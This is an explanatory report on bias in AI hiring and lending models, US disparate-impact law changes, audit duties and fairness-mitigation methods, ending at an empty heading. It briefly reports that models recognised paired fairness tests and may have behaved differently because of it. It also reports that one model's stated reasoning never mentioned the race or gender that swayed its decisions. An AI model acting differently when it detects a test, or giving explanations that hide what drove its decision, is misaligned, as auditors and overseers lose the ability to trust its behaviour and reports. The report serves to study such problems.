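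A paired test is useful because the auditor doesn't need to know who is qualified. Both copies have the same qualifications, so a consistent difference in their assessments must come from the signal. But the signal may carry more than race or sex, since a name can also suggest class or nationality.

A paired test also misses a lot of bias. If software deletes names before scoring, swapping names will make no difference, even if the model penalizes people for other clues to their group. Real applicants from different groups also differ in work history and writing style. Suppose a model gives too much credit for unpaid internships, which richer applicants can more easily afford. Both copies of an application list the same internships, so the test won't detect the problem.

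An auditor has to compare selection rates among real applicants to detect that kind of problem, which Gaebler and colleagues also did. GPT-3.5 gave its top score of 5 to Black and Hispanic applicants more often than to White applicants, but White applicants were more likely to score at least 4. The estimates were imprecise, and the groups may have differed in their qualifications. A paired test can help separate those differences from the effect of the name.

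### Audits of recent hiring models

The best evidence on recent models suggests that names alone now have little effect. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency medical triage. They used 12 profiles in each area and gave each profile 40 names. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four.

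None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial or gender groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, applicants with Black-sounding names scored about 0.05 points higher than those with White-sounding names, and the gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points. With extra data, the researchers could rule out all but a very small penalty in hiring rankings, but they could not rule out a larger one in lending or triage.

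An applicant's place on the list mattered at least as much as race or gender. Being listed first raised a candidate by an average of 0.11 places.

When four profiles that differed only in name appeared together, the models in the study always ranked them as tied. Asked afterward what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They may have tied the candidates because they recognized the test, or because the profiles were otherwise identical. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on profiles of varying quality, which the models described as a fairness test only 2% of the time.

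Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the direction of bias has changed over time. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favored White names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. None of the later models significantly favored White names or men. Llama 3.1 8B favored Black names by 3.0 points, and Claude 3 Haiku favored women by 5.8. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap. Only one of the 14 models came from 2023, which weakens the evidence for a reversal.

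Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found that eight models from 2024 or earlier generally gave moderately higher scores to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to White ones. A likely cause is alignment training, a later stage of training in which developers adjust a model's responses to make them more acceptable. The published version of the study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that efforts to correct bias may have produced the pattern. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) supports this explanation. Across 29 models, it found an advantage for women and Black candidates and a disadvantage for disabled candidates. Alignment had shifted the models' internal representations in the same directions.

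### Why studies disagree

Some studies disagree because they give models different tasks. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men in every combination of model and assigned role. A model could therefore favor women when choosing whom to interview and still suggest paying them less.

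The result also depends on how gender is signalled. In that study, male versions contained words such as "decisive" and female versions contained words such as "empathetic". When the researchers used the same descriptions for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it explained roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

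Comparing candidates directly can also change the result. In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test about charitable aid, models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them together. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage and did not find it.

Realistic details can reveal bias that a simple test misses. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first confirmed that instructions not to discriminate kept racial and gender gaps close to zero in simple hiring tests. They then kept those instructions but added a company's name, location and culture description, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black or female candidates. Removing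 the diversity-related phrases from Meta's culture description made little difference.

Asking models to explain their reasoning eliminated the gaps in one setting, but the gaps returned when the researchers told the models to be selective. The explanations also didn't reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

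These gaps can affect final decisions even though they may look small and a human usually decides. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated models that had racial preferences. Even when the bias was moderate, people followed the models' recommendations up to 90% of the time.

### Bias in the reasons for refusing a loan

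A fairness audit of decisions alone can miss bias in the explanations. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) created 8,373 pairs from real mortgage applications that lenders had denied. Both versions in a pair had the same applicant finances, but one came from a neighborhood with a large minority population and the other from a mostly White neighborhood with a similar income level.

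Three of the four models denied the minority-neighborhood versions significantly more often. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of the Hispanic-neighborhood versions and 34.0% of the White-neighborhood ones. The fourth model, Mistral 7B, made nearly equal decisions but gave different reasons. When it denied both versions of an application in the same New York comparison, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighborhood versions and 7.7% of the White-neighborhood ones. Applicants can't easily fix or dispute a problem described only as "other".

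Instructions to be fair had inconsistent effects. The table shows the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points.

| Model | No fairness instruction | Told to ignore the neighborhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

The researchers used small models and gave them no credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighborhood. The input also included the percentage of the neighborhood's residents who belonged to minority groups. A lender could leave that figure out, although an address might reveal much the same thing.

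### Dialect

A person's dialect shows throughout their writing, so removing it means rewriting the text. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets that expressed the same thing in African American English and in standard American English. Three models generally rated the African American English versions as less intelligent, polite and articulate. The differences were larger when the models received both versions together, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3.

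The researchers tried to correct this by training Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions the same ratings. When the model rated tweets separately, the differences shrank for about half of the 12 traits and grew for others. The results were also mixed when it compared tweets directly.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) began this line of research. The researchers tested 12 models, the newest being GPT-4, and found that the models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When defendants were described as murderers, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American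 English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English.

When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions. Training on human feedback seemed to have improved the models' statements about race without changing their responses to dialect. A model can therefore favor Black names and still penalize Black applicants for how they write, and a paired test that changes only names will miss that penalty. The effect on hiring is less clear because tweets are much less formal than most job applications.

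### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop models from using race and gender internally. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers compared the average activations for texts about Black people with those for texts about White people, and used the difference to find a direction that represents race. They did the same for gender.

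They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction (with length 1), v · u is the activation's position along u, and b is the midpoint. If the two groups average 2 and 6, the midpoint is 4, and activations at 5.5 and 2.5 both move to 4. The edit changes nothing at right angles to u. The researchers applied it to every word or word fragment, at every layer of the model.

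The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to less than one. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college alumni network, such as the one for Morehouse, a historically Black college, even though the researchers had found the direction using other signals. This suggests that the models were inferring race from the college. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

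The method requires access to a model's internals, so an employer that rents a model over the internet usually can't use it. The study covered only Black and White candidates and men and women, and most of its tests had no detailed job description. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that such edits do not guarantee fairness, because a protected attribute can be entangled with information the task requires. An employer would still need to compare results for real applicants.

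## What does the law require, and have audit duties worked?

Few employers or lenders compare their results across groups of real applicants unless a law or a regulator gives them a reason to. In the United States, the main reason has been the disparate impact doctrine, under which a company may have to justify a gap between groups and so wants to find it before someone else does. The federal government has been abandoning this doctrine since 2025. New York City, several states and the EU have created duties specific to algorithms, but legislators have already postponed or weakened some of them.

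President Trump's Executive Order 14281, issued on April 23, 2025, directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026), which opposes the change. An executive order can't repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so agencies have had to proceed one law at a time. The Justice Department began in December 2025 with its rules for organizations that receive federal money. Agencies turned to credit and employment in 2026.

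### The new credit rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), passed in 1974, covers car loans, credit cards, mortgages and other credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau interprets it through Regulation B, which had referred to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, since 1977. A Bureau rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 deletes the test and states that the ECOA does not recognize disparate impact liability. The Bureau received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell (2026).

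The Bureau's main reason is the statute's wording. According to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*, the Bureau contends that the ECOA, unlike some other discrimination laws, has no language providing for disparate impact. The ECOA forbids discriminating against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and other attributes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main employment statute, also forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" people because of such attributes, which is easier to read as a rule about effects.

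Critics reply that the 1977 regulation cited the ECOA's legislative history as evidence that Congress did intend an effects test. NCLC adds that Congress, courts and regulators have consistently accepted this reading for 50 years. Courts would once have given that history great weight, but the current Supreme Court gives priority to a statute's text. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a blog on consumer finance law, expects the dispute to reach that court and thinks its conservative majority may well agree with the Bureau.

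The new rule still treats the deliberate use of a proxy, such as choosing postcodes to keep Black applicants out, as intentional discrimination. But a lender does not violate the rule if its model learns the same pattern without the lender intending it, as with the lender with two districts.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations filed the first in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. Two of the other plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fairness testing, so they also have a commercial interest in the case. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending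 Protections*). The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that credit discrimination persists, sometimes disguised by AI-based products.

### The employment memo

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel interprets the law for federal agencies. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026) concludes that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional.

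The argument starts from the principle that the government may not discriminate by race or pressure anyone else to do so. Nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so a law that punishes unequal results exposes nearly every employer to lawsuits. An employer's easiest protection is to adjust its hiring until the results are equal across groups. The Office therefore concludes that the law, as the EEOC applies it, pushes employers toward racial quotas.

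Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. The city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, found that White candidates had done better, and threw out the results for fear of a disparate impact suit. The court ruled that the city had discriminated by doing so, because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The court did not decide whether disparate impact law is constitutional.

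The Justice Department's memo keeps a much narrower version of disparate impact liability under Title VII, as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination that is hard to prove directly, and tightens each of the three steps in a claim. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes the memo as declaring this liability unconstitutional, but the memo's text does not go that far.

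| Step | EEOC guidelines and earlier practice | The memo |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a gap | A substantial difference in selection rates is enough to require a justification | The plaintiff must prove that one specific practice caused the gap |
| Justifying it | The employer conducts a detailed study of whether the test measures or predicts job performance | The practice only has to be a rational way to serve a valid business purpose; aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores presumptively qualify |
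| Offering an alternative | The plaintiff identifies a practice that serves the employer about as well with a smaller gap | The plaintiff must prove that the alternative is equally effective, including in cost |

Suppose an employer's screening model passes 50% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants, and another version would pass 50% and 42% but predict job performance very slightly less accurately. Under the guidelines, the employer would need a study to defend the first model, while under the memo it would need only a plausible link between the scores and the job. The second version would not count as an alternative under the memo because it is less effective. If experts disagreed about whether it was less effective, the Office would defer to the employer. Many pairs of models are about equally accurate, so this deference could decide many cases.

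The memo also affects employers who want to fix a gap voluntarily. The Office considers even a neutral change to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer who audits a model and replaces it to help Black applicants may risk a lawsuit, while one who never audits is safe. The Office also objects that employers often have to study their results by race to find out whether the guidelines apply to them. Bloomberg Government reports that the memo could complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing.

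The memo's argument is weakest on *Griggs*, the case that established disparate impact. The lower courts had found that Duke Power did not intend to discriminate, and the Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway because Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, and points to the company's segregated jobs and the timing of its new test. The Office may be right about the history, but the court gave a different reason for its decision. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, with a requirement that practices be "consistent with business necessity". The Office reads "necessity" to mean "convenient" or "helpful", which is hard to justify.

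The constitutional worry has more support. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact liability but warned that, without limits, it could lead to quotas. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting rights case, the court interpreted another law about discriminatory results as requiring a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Office relies heavily on both decisions.

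The opinion binds federal agencies but not courts (National Law Review, *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact*, 2026). The EEOC has since sent its proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). In December 2026, the commission voted 2–1 to stop collecting employers' reports on the race and sex of their workers (Hsu, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). It had required these reports since 1966 and used them to look for signs of discrimination.

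### Claims that remain

The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory (2026) advises employers that workers and applicants can still bring their own disparate impact suits under Title VII unless courts decide otherwise. Borrowers can still argue that the ECOA covers disparate impact, but the statute protects lenders who rely in good faith on the Bureau's official rules, even if a court later strikes those rules down.

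Mortgage applicants have more legal protection. The Fair Housing Act also applies to home loans, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims, a ruling no agency can reverse. A bank could therefore face a disparate impact claim over its mortgage model even though the same claim over its car loan model would fail.

Age is another exception. The Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims for age discrimination in 2005, and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left those claims alone because courts do not treat age classifications as inherently suspect.

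*Mobley v. Workday* is the best-known US lawsuit over hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the judge allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

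State law can also fill some of the gap. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that it had not tested its underwriting models for disparate impact. One input was the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

### Who has to test?

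A ban on disparate impact gives companies a reason to test their systems, but only some of the newer laws require them to.

| Place | What the law requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | An independent audit of hiring and promotion tools within the year before use, with a published summary | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California | No audit, but evidence of testing, or the lack of it, can count in a discrimination case; employers must keep records for four years | October 2025 |
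| Illinois | No audit, but employers may not use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and must tell people they are using it | January 2026 |
| Colorado | Notices, explanations and human review of unfavorable decisions | January 2027 |
| European Union | Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, manage risks and document the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |

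California's approach is the least direct. An employer sued for discrimination can cite careful testing in its defense, and the plaintiff can cite the lack of it. This gives employers a reason to test but doesn't prescribe a method. Illinois bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected attributes, but an employer could comply and still use a model with many other proxies.

Colorado's original law, passed in 2024, was the most ambitious in the country. It would have required companies to assess each high-stakes system every year and to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with the narrower law in the table, which drops the yearly assessments.

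The EU AI Act treats discrimination partly as a matter of product safety. Before selling a high-risk system, its developer must check whether the training data could lead to discrimination and take steps to prevent it. For most systems used in hiring, credit and public benefits, the developer assesses its own compliance. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to assess credit or price life and health insurance, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. The law sets no numerical limit on how much a system's results may differ between groups.

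These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. There is therefore no evidence yet on how well they work. (New permissions to use sensitive data for bias testing already apply.)

### New York City's missing audits

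New York City's Local Law 144 is the main test so far of mandatory public audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required audits and notices, much as a job seeker would. They found 18 audits and 13 notices.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some probably didn't use hiring algorithms, and the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if its output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or can override a human's conclusion. An employer can decide that its recruiters have the final say and publish nothing. An outsider can't tell whether that employer is exempt or breaking the law, so the researchers called the result "null compliance" instead of noncompliance.

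Employers also have an incentive not to publish their audit results, because an impact ratio of 0.6 gives potential plaintiffs a reason to investigate. The fine for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 for each violation, and employers risk it only if the city notices.

New York City rarely enforced its law on hiring algorithms, according to an audit that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The department responsible for enforcement relied mainly on complaints and received only two in the law's first two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's help line with questions about hiring algorithms, 75% of their test calls never reached the right department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

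Complaints are a poor way to enforce this kind of law. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know whether software made the decision, how it treated other people or whether the employer should have published an audit.

The audits that employers do publish have weaknesses, including missing data on race and results pooled across employers. Local Law 144 also doesn't require employers to act on a gap. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 every year and still comply, though it might violate other discrimination laws.

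### How lenders test their models

Lenders, by contrast, have faced federal examinations for decades. Examiners regularly visit large banks and can ask to see how the banks check their models for discrimination, even if no one has complained. To find out what these examinations achieve, Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists from dozens of organizations, before the Bureau finished changing its rules.

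Everyone interviewed at a lender covered by fair lending law described a team dedicated to preventing discrimination. Earlier research found that companies outside these laws do not always have one. The teams usually sort models by risk first, then run the most thorough tests on models that approve or price loans and fewer tests on those with little effect on customers.

Next, staff check the inputs for protected attributes and obvious proxies. They ask whether each input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness and measure how strongly it correlates with protected attributes. Some institutions sort inputs into green, yellow and red lists. Green inputs have a clear and defensible link to credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and red ones can't go into a model.

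For the riskiest models, the team then tests for disparate impact. Common measures include impact ratios and differences in average scores between groups. Most lenders estimate race from names and addresses, a method that became standard after the Bureau published a paper on it in 2014. The law also covers attributes such as age, national origin and religion, but one engineer said lenders tested mainly for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

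The standards for passing vary widely. One lawyer's institution compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate and considered the model low-risk if it did not widen the gap between groups. Suppose 10% of Black borrowers and 6% of White borrowers defaulted in the past. A model that predicted the same rates would pass, even if another model could assess individual borrowers just as well and decline fewer creditworthy Black applicants. Another lawyer's firm often skipped statistical tests for models that used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify using those models.

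If a model fails, developers usually use "drop-one" analysis, in which they remove one input, retrain the model, check whether the gap has narrowed, and repeat with the next input. This made sense for models with a dozen inputs, but several people thought it no longer worked for complex ones. A few lenders instead generate thousands of models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best. Most lenders avoid newer methods that use protected attributes during training, because they fear that courts would treat this as disparate treatment.

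### Walls and vetoes

The same fear explains why many lenders give data on race only to a separate testing team. At some institutions, the people who build the models can't see the test results either. One engineer described colleagues who were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it, so they had to guess at a fix and send the model back for another test.

Separating the developers who build a model from the people who test it for disparities makes it harder for a developer to put race into the model, but it also keeps the people best placed to fix a disparity from understanding it. One engineer left a company partly because of this arrangement. Some lenders have begun to let a single team do both jobs, finishing its best model before testing it for disparities.

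Even when the testing team finds a fairer model, it usually can't insist that the lender use it. Executives weigh the legal risk against the cost and can keep the original. Many interviewees said their firms would accept almost no loss of performance. One outside specialist, who also worked as a lawyer, said that if the original model scored 0.50 on a measure of how well it separates people who default from people who repay, where 1 is perfect, some modelers would reject an alternative that scored 0.49.

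The same specialist thought this was inconsistent, because lenders often let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. A 2.5% fall from 0.50 would leave performance at 0.4875, which is worse than the alternative the modelers rejected. Lenders can therefore reject a model with a smaller racial gap over a loss of accuracy that they would otherwise tolerate.

Much of the work therefore goes into defending models instead of changing them. Lenders prepare memos for examiners that list the inputs, the test results, any fairer models they found and why they didn't use them. One former regulator said several companies would accept no loss of performance. An engineer who had also worked as a regulator saw a large difference between lenders who wanted to show they were trying and those who wanted to find a better model.

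### Examinations and lawsuits

Despite these problems, the people in the study clearly attributed the testing to legal pressure. One bank lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". The same lawyer worried more about examinations than lawsuits, because the bank went through examinations all the time. Insurers did not face similar requirements, and someone who worked with them had not seen them test regularly for bias and did not expect them to start voluntarily.

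Examinations have several advantages over lawsuits for getting companies to test. They don't depend on a victim who knows what happened, and they recur, so lenders have to keep their records up to date. Examiners can also ask for changes before anything reaches court. Because examinations are confidential, a lender can show an examiner a bad result without revealing it to potential plaintiffs, which may be why lenders seem more willing to test than New York employers are to post audits. But confidentiality also keeps outsiders from seeing whether the examiners are doing a good job. Black and colleagues think this secrecy helps explain why AI policymakers have paid so little attention to fair lending.

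The interviews are good evidence about procedures and motives, but they can't show how much discrimination the testing prevented. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts. They approached more than 100 people, most of whom did not take part, and interviewed nobody from small lenders or state regulators. Compliance staff and specialists who sell testing also have reasons to believe their work matters, and some may have made their employers' practices sound better than they were. But many of them criticized those practices freely, which makes the less flattering findings more believable.

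The comparison with New York is imperfect because lenders have had about 50 years to adapt to fair lending law, and they already employed statisticians and answered to financial regulators. Local Law 144 was new and applied to employers of every kind, many of which bought their software from other companies. Still, the contrast suggests that an audit duty needs a regulator who checks without waiting for complaints and can ask what the company did about the results. New York's law provided for neither. Fair lending examinations didn't depend on complaints and partly covered how lenders responded to the results. Under them, lenders tested their models routinely but were much less willing to accept even small losses for a fairer model.

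Examinations also depend on what the current government wants examiners to look for. Before the Bureau changed Regulation B, it announced in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence". According to Black and colleagues, this in effect ended its review of potential disparate impact without a new law or regulation. If the people they interviewed were right about what drove their work, many lenders will now test less.

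## How can fairness be built into a system, and what does it cost?

A developer who finds an unjustified gap between groups can change the model at several points. Each change requires information about people's groups at a different time, and that timing often determines whether an organization can use the change.

| Change | What the developer alters | Whose group the developer must know, and when |
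|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | The outcome the model predicts | Nobody's in training; test records, to see whether the gap narrows |
| Reweighting data | How much each past record counts | Everyone in the training data, before training |
| Constraint or penalty | What training rewards | Everyone in the training data, during training |
| Separate thresholds | The score each group needs | Test records, to set the thresholds, then every new applicant |
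| Searching many models | Which trained model goes into use | Test records, after training |

Choosing a better target can achieve a lot, as it did when researchers replaced medical cost with illness.

Reweighting removes the link between group and outcome in the training data. Suppose the data has 100 people from each of two groups, and past staff approved 60 from group A and 40 from group B. The developer counts each approved person as 50/60 of a record in group A and 50/40 in group B, and each rejected person as 50/40 in group A and 50/60 in group B. Approvals then make up half of each group's weighted records.

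A penalty changes the quantity that training minimizes to

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

If the penalty weight λ is 0, the model is trained as usual. A larger λ allows more error in order to reduce the gap between groups. Developers can instead set a maximum gap as a constraint. In another version, a second model predicts people's groups from the first model's scores, and training penalizes the first model when those predictions are correct. One engineer told Black and colleagues that a related technique had worked far better than removing inputs one at a time.

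*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to make a model fairer. Changing the data works with any type of model, but relabeling past outcomes involves subjective judgments. Adding a penalty for unfairness during training can balance fairness and accuracy directly, but the developer must control the training process. Changing the decision thresholds works even on a finished model bought from a vendor, but it can't add information that the model's scores lack.

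### Averaging out the attribute

Another method uses the attribute in training and then removes its influence. The developer trains a model that includes the attribute, calculates the score each applicant would get as a member of each group, and averages those scores with the same weights for everyone:

h(x) = Σₐ E[Y | x, a] P(a)

P(a) is usually group a's share of all applicants. The lender doesn't need to know a new applicant's group. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* credits the method to Lindholm and colleagues, who proposed it for insurance in 2022.

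In the two-district lender example, the loan officers approved 80% of group A and 40% of group B in both districts, and a model that includes group learns these rates. Group A makes up 55% of applicants, so averaging the rates by group share gives a score of 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.62 in both North and South, where the blind model gave 0.76 and 0.48. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender now approves everyone, and the gap disappears.

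Averaging doesn't correct the target, though. The model still predicts what prejudiced officers would have decided, which is weak evidence of who will repay. Their prejudice also keeps the scores too low. If the officers had treated everyone like group A, both districts would score 0.8, so a bank with a threshold of 0.7 would approve everyone instead of no one.

The method also does not remove prejudice that varies with the other inputs. Suppose the officers had approved 60% of group B in North but only 30% in South, and 80% of group A in both. The averaged scores would be 0.71 for North and 0.575 for South, and a threshold of 0.6 would again reject every applicant from South, where most of group B lives.

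If the difference between groups is real, averaging makes the scores less accurate. Suppose the groups' true repayment rates were 80% and 40%. Then 76% of applicants in North and 48% in South would repay, so a score of 0.62 would be wrong by 14 points in each district. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2019) says that all methods for removing proxy effects, including its own, give up calibration.

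Ghili and colleagues' method, "train then mask", includes the protected attribute in training and then gives every applicant the same value for it, for example by treating everyone as a woman. The developer then shifts all the scores by the same amount to make the decisions as accurate as possible. The researchers recommend the method partly for cases where a group does better than others despite discrimination. If officers marked women down but still approved more women than men, masking would remove the penalty, while a method that equalized selection rates would reduce women's approvals further.

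The groups' estimates can also be combined in ways other than averaging. In an example from *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026), the proposed insurance price generally falls between the estimates for women and men, but for riskier customers it rises toward the men's estimate and eventually exceeds it.

### Reducing what one input reveals

Lenders usually delete an input they consider a proxy and lose whatever legitimate information it carried. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test for proxies and a way to keep part of their value.

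Common measures of association average over everyone, so they can miss an input that reveals the group of only a few people. Sharma's test looks for the most revealing value or range of values. It flags an input if the group's share of the people with that value is at least

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants. The lender chooses B, which is how many times as common the value must be inside the group as outside it. If B is 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half of applicants and 37% for a group that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would almost never flag a proxy for the smaller group.

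In one simulation, an input revealed group membership only within a narrow range. Sharma's measure gave 0.78, just below the threshold of 0.83. A standard measure gave 0.52, where 0.5 means no association.

The result of the test depends heavily on the threshold B. For the lender with two districts, a North address is 7.4 times as common in group A as in group B, and a South address is 4.9 times as common in group B as in group A. District would pass the test if the threshold were 19 and fail if it were 3.

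The second part of the method trains an "adjuster", which uses the applicant's other inputs to calculate a correction and adds it to the flagged input. The adjuster is trained to make the flagged input reveal less about the applicant's group while changing that input as little as possible. The developer needs to know people's groups to train the adjuster but not to score new applicants.

Sharma tried this on California census data with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. With B set at 3, the test flagged education, because people without a high school diploma were disproportionately from the census category "some other race". Deleting education lowered the model's ranking score from 0.896 to 0.887, where 1 is perfect. One adjusted version cut that group's largest share in any education range from 29% to 16% and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that deletion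 lost.

The method treats inputs one at a time, so several inputs that each pass can still reveal someone's group when combined. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the method.

### Penalties for irrelevant traits

Many methods for building fairness into a model use the protected attribute in training but withhold it when the model makes decisions. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue that a model trained this way to close a gap between groups may favor people for resembling the disadvantaged group.

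Researchers simulated an employer that had always hired on work experience alone. Women had less experience on average, so it hired fewer of them. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. The researchers then trained a model to equalize hiring rates between men and women without using sex as an input. It nearly equalized the rates by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience whom the employer would have hired, and accepted some less experienced men with long hair.

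More ordinary inputs can play the same role as hair length. The researchers also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's program in computer science. Faculty had admitted men and women at similar rates, so the researchers added bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women to rejections. The other inputs predicted sex only weakly, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Even so, a model trained to narrow the gap between men and women rejected 43 students whom the ordinary model would have admitted, including five women whose files resembled men's.

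*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such a model can favor applicants in fields that have attracted more women, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. This would put a woman who chose machine learning at a disadvantage and teach applicants that it is safer to make the traditional choice.

Lipton and colleagues recommend using a separate threshold for each group instead. If a college has decided what share of each group to admit, the most accurate rule is to take the highest-scoring people in each group. Under any other rule with the same shares, the college would pass over someone in favor of a less promising member of the same group. They compared the approaches on five public datasets.

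| Prediction and attribute | Ordinary model: impact ratio (accuracy) | Blind model trained to close the gap: impact ratio (accuracy) | Separate thresholds, at the blind model's accuracy: impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | 0.31 (85%) | 0.29 (85%) | 0.53 |
| Credit card default, by sex | 0.88 (82%) | 0.85 (74%) | 1.00 |
| Response to marketing, by marital status | 0.82 (89%) | 1.02 (89%) | 1.00 |
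| Employees leaving, by marital status | 0.65 (87%) | 0.69 (86%) | 1.00 |
| Customers leaving, by marital status | 0.49 (80%) | 0.84 (79%) | 1.00 |

The blind method used an approximation, which explains some of its poor results. The theoretical argument doesn't depend on the approximation, but it assumes that the scores are accurate within each group. If a group's records are sparse or biased, its highest scorers may not be its best candidates.

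### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

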